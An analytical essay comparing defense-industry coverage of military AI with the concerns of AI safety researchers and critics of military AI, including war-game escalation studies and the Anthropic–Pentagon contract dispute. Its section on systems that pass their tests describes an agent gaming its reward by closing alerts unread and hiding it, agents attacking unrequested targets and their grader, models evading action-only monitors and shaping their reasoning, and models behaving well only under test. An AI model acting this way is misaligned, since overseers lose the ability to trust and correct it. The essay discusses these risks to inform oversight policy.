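In 2021, speakers said more about who would be responsible for a system. Greer named "the person who owns the weapons system", while Thomas Kenney of U.S. Special Operations Command said responsibility was shared by coders, testers and the people who set the requirements. Kenney also said that commanders should come to trust AI in stages, much as the Army trains a private before handing over a heavy weapon. Building trust in stages and naming someone responsible are both sensible, but a person can be responsible for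 a system without being able to stop it in time. Greer said the aim was for commanders to use AI "without any kind of hesitation", although some hesitation would have helped the people in the mock fire.

Stanley's figures for Operation Epic Fury do not show how much control people had. About 25 fire-support cells working at the pace in Army doctrine could have handled all 13,000 targets in the 38 days. A single cell working around the clock would have had about four minutes per target. AFCEA did not report how many cells or people took part, and its article does not mention civilian harm. Stanley used the phrase "absolutely terrifying" only for how far the department still has to go.

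AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next 'Failure of Imagination'*, from September 2026, is more cautious. It discusses whether AI could have connected the scattered clues before the September 11, 2001, attacks and cites Lt. Col. Mark Bailey's warning about false positives. SIGNAL's writer suggests that keeping a human in the loop could help.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard that job might be. Suppose an AI screens 10 million visitors, 20 of whom are plotting an attack. If it flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about 100,000 false alarms and 20 correct flags. At half an hour per file, 25 analysts could review all the flagged visitors in a year, which a government could easily afford. But only about one in 5,000 of those visitors would be a plotter, and an analyst who has cleared the last 4,000 people may not check the next one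 carefully.

David Cattler, a former head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, raised a less familiar problem in the same article. NATO needs all 32 of its members to agree. If each used a different AI model, they could reach different conclusions from the same data, and Cattler asked how they would reconcile them. He recommended more safeguards, with a human in the loop to verify results. Human review could catch an error within one country, but it wouldn't settle which country's model the allies should trust.

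### Ten articles compared

The ten articles below include Lawrence's columns, reports from AFCEA events, and articles found by searching for SIGNAL's coverage of AI risks. The sample isn't random, and the searches favored articles about risk, so the table can't show how often SIGNAL covers it. An "outside critic" is someone independent of the military, its contractors and AFCEA who argues for limits or greater caution.

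| Date | Article | Employer of speaker or author | Case for speed | Risk named | Remedy | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Rescue Robots* | Georgia Tech | None | Over-trust | None | No |
| 2019 | Lawrence's *AI Is Ready Now* | Accenture Federal Services | AI has matured | Expecting too much | Small first steps | No |
| About 2021 | *Making Sure AI Is Ethical* | Special Operations Command, Intel | Praise for DoD's pace | Systems commanders can't trust | Explanation, gradual use | No |
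| Early 2025 | Lawrence, in *Trailblazing Technologies* | AFCEA | Keeping a competitive edge | None | None | No |
| Early 2025 | *Trusting AI* | AFCEA | Dominance in future wars | Over-trust, AI-assisted attacks | Cybersecurity | No |
| March 2025 | AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* | George Mason University, industry | Not its subject | Untested AI | Regular testing | Yes |
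| 2025 | *Innovation and Modernization* | AFCEA | Small leads matter | None from AI itself | None | No |
| February 2026 | *Every Warfighting Function* | Navy, Marine Corps, Lockheed Martin | Faster work everywhere | Unaccredited tools, in passing | None | No |
| August 2026 | *DOW, DIA* | DoD, Capitol AI | More targets per day | None | None | No |
| September 2026 | *Failure of Imagination* | Mostly former officials | Connecting clues | False alarms, conflicting models, cyberattacks | Human checks, access controls | No |

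The critic is Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University. She was among the speakers at AFCEA's TechNet Emergence conference who warned about AI that nobody has properly tested. She has some connection to AFCEA, since her university ran the 2021 symposium with it. The September 2026 article quotes two university experts and a think-tank analyst, but they mainly discuss intelligence sharing and cyberattacks, and all three have worked in government.

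Ethics was the main subject of the 2021 report, while "trusted AI" was one item on a conference program in Lawrence's early 2025 column on new technologies. But the coverage did not simply become less cautious after 2021, since the September 2026 article contains more specific warnings than the 2021 report. Some of the clearest come from Cattler, who no longer works for the government and doesn't have to carry out Hegseth's order.

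In its brochure for prospective members, AFCEA promises journalism that "bridges government and industry perspectives". SIGNAL quotes both groups, and they sometimes disagree about risk. It quotes far fewer people who think the military should not build a particular system at all.

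## How does this differ from the views of AI safety researchers and critics of military AI?

Defense officials responded directly to AI safety advocates in May 2023 at TechNet Cyber, AFCEA's Baltimore conference. In March, an open letter had asked AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

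John Sherman, DoD's chief information officer, rejected a pause. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*. Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who led the agency that runs DoD's networks, told reporters that a pause would be "a mistake" for the same reason, MeriTalk reported. Skinner had opened his keynote a day earlier with a minute of text and audio made by generative AI. He then asked companies to help DoD learn to use the technology "faster and better than the adversary," according to DefenseScoop's *DISA boss asks for industry help to leverage generative AI*.

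These replies only partly addressed the letter, which did not ask DoD to stop using the models it already had. Skinner also told reporters that generative AI would help novices write malware more than it would help US adversaries. If he was right, a pause would have given those adversaries less of an advantage than he and Sherman feared.

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, was much more worried. He said he was "scared to death" that people would trust chatbots too much when the tools were built without safeguards and users could not check the answers. He also expected adversaries to use the fluent text for disinformation. He did not share the fears of Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which he compared to Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT* reports that he told a room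 full of software vendors, many of them selling AI, "don't just sell us the generation. Work on detection." He also said that clean data and a dashboard would meet most of the demand he heard for AI.

Even so, Martell opposed a pause. He said that the United States would lose its lead if it stopped for six months, and that philosophers and ethicists should help decide how to use AI over the longer term. Demarest reported for C4ISRNET that Sherman repeated his objection three weeks later at the GEOINT Symposium, another group's conference, where he rejected "taking a knee for six months".

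Martell's technical argument that a language model "does not reason" is now out of date, because by 2026 models could solve hard problems by working through many steps. His worry about over-trust has held up better, since people may find it even harder to doubt a machine that is usually right.

### From a pause to a slowdown

By 2026 some AI company leaders were themselves asking for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the ways that training can go wrong. He proposes first having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among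 democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Sherman could have agreed with that. The disagreement is now mostly about whether to slow down while staying ahead.

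Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably to the September essay. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on the pace of development could protect the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

### Systems that pass their tests and still go wrong

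AFCEA's speakers mostly ask whether a system is secure, authorized and accurate. AI safety researchers also ask whether it is aligned, since a system could pass every security check and still pursue aims that nobody intended.

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding behavior that scores well, and a model may learn to raise its score without doing the job. Suppose the Army rewards a network-defense agent for reducing the number of unresolved alerts. Instead of investigating the alerts, the agent could close them unread or switch off the sensor that produces them. This could happen without any attack on the agent, and a test on last year's alerts might not reveal it. If the agent had also learned that people interrupt its work when they notice this behavior, it might hide what it was doing. In the worst case, which researchers call loss of control, people could no longer correct or stop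 the system.

AI agents have already behaved somewhat like this. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, a large group of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and, according to Amodei, tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei, who heads a competing AI company, fears that more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a forecast, but the incident shows that an agent can choose a target without its operators' direction.

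One defense is to have a second AI monitor an AI agent's actions, and often the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them, and try to block harmful actions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that "Alignment is not solved" and that this kind of oversight is therefore more important. The institute, which tests new models before release, found that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals.

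When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the testers had asked for an escape, this measures ability more than any tendency to escape unprompted, but the result still matters to a military that plans to rely on monitors. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they anticipated.

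Some AFCEA speakers come fairly close to these concerns. Gaurang Dave of the Marine Corps wanted continuous monitoring after authorization, and Martell had said three years earlier that every model is "already stale" when a customer gets it. But they were talking about falling accuracy and security flaws. The regular tests that catch those problems would probably miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

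### Why a race changes the calculation

Defense advocates of AI adoption reply that a rival may build the dangerous system anyway, so American caution would only affect who has it first. Safety researchers answer that racing leaves everyone less time to find faults, and that an uncontrolled AI could also harm countries that didn't build it.

Suppose two countries are building powerful AI, and a serious accident in either would harm both. To use invented numbers, each has a 10% chance of an accident if it hurries and 2% if it takes care.

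| Choices | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| Both hurry | 19% |
| One hurries, one takes care | About 12% |
| Both take care | About 4% |

If only one country slows down, both become safer, but that country bears all the disadvantages of falling behind and still faces a 12% risk. Sherman's argument is strong in that situation. If both slow down, the risk falls by almost four-fifths, which is the argument for an agreement. The answer therefore depends a lot on whether each side can check what the other is doing. In 2023 Sherman treated the rivals' behavior as fixed. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, though he accepts that verifying compliance would be hard.

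The example also assumes that accidents harm others besides the military using the system. A faulty tool for sorting supply requests would mostly hurt the military that bought it, and in that case the ordinary comparison of the harm from delay with the risk of failure works well enough.

### Objections to AI that works as intended

Alignment research tries to make a system do what its owner wants, but critics of military AI argue that a targeting system could do exactly that and still kill civilians, because its owner accepted too many errors or gave people too little time to check its targets.

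In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to ban those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others with restrictions on their targets, where and how long they operate, and whether civilians are present, as long as a person could intervene and switch them off in time. This goes much further than asking officials to adopt AI responsibly, because it would ban some weapons even if they had passed DoD's tests.

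Much military AI falls outside those rules because it recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. A congressional human rights commission discussed this problem in Washington on September 16, 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as telling the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation, and that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the speed can make it difficult to tell afterward whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

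DoD policy requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The witnesses argued that a military can satisfy this on paper while the person does little except agree with the system. Trainers could test for this in exercises by slipping known mistakes into a system's recommendations. If reviewers approved most of those mistakes, the human control would be nominal. Congress would learn far more from the share of errors caught than from an assurance that a human is in the loop.

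Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, raised a related problem about accountability. Small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it recommended a target. An officer can therefore be formally responsible for a strike that nobody can properly explain. Chapa did not call for abandoning military AI, but he wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit it. He also called for more AI education across the military.

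Military Times reported in March that a deadly strike on a school in Iran had raised concerns about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. Civilian deaths alone do not show that AI chose the target or that a slower process would have spared the victims. To establish either, investigators need records of what the AI recommended and what the reviewers saw.

A system can have a low overall error rate and still be biased against one group. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of civilians as fighters. If half the civilians are young men, the error rate could be 3.8% for them and 0.2% for everyone else. A commander who saw only the average would not know that young men were 19 times as likely to be flagged by mistake. AFCEA's speakers often ask for more data, but critics would also want to know whom the errors affect and whether the military should use the system at all.

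### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested the fear of escalation directly by having language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. The study covered five models and three starting situations, one peaceful, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and it would not be sensible to use that version in a command post.

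Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Larger strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

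Neither result measures how likely an AI adviser would be to start a war. The models had only the information in the games, no real people could die, and a game about a nuclear crisis may encourage nuclear moves. Newer models may also play differently. But the experiments are a good reason to test any system that advises commanders in a crisis, including its advice on backing down. AFCEA's Cyber Committee published its white paper about nine months after the 2024 study first appeared and recommended "precise calibration" for cyber defense agents. Similar experiments could show whether the calibration had worked.

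### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's bans on using its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans reached the courts. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Anthropic won a $200 million DoD contract in July 2025 with restrictions the department accepted at the time. Hegseth's January 2026 order then required contracts to allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two bans.

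On February 27 Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In early March he designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier's products from defense systems on security grounds. DoD also had a practical concern. An under secretary wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails, and cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. This raised concern that the software might stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

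Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More reliable AI could weaken the first objection but not the second.

DoD's worry about a model refusing to work during an operation is reasonable. It is much less clear that DoD should have labeled the company a security threat, since it could have ended the contract and found another supplier, as Rosen points out. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful" wording but reportedly negotiated its own safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much its limits differ from those DoD rejected. Rosen's broader criticism, which applies to both companies, is that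 a supplier's terms of use are a poor substitute for law, and the main US rules on autonomous weapons are department policy that officials can change without Congress.

The courts have split because Hegseth issued two designations under different laws. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was issued under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a company can create a supply chain risk without bad motives, and that DoD had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

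The second designation therefore remained in force. DoD was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, arguing that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported on October 21. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

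Web searches found no SIGNAL article or AFCEA session about the dispute, though there may have been some. AFCEA's audience had an obvious interest in the dispute. On the day Judge Lin ruled, a counselor to Palantir sat on the purchasing panel at AFCEA's intelligence summit. Anthropic had reportedly questioned Palantir, a contractor, about the use of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president.
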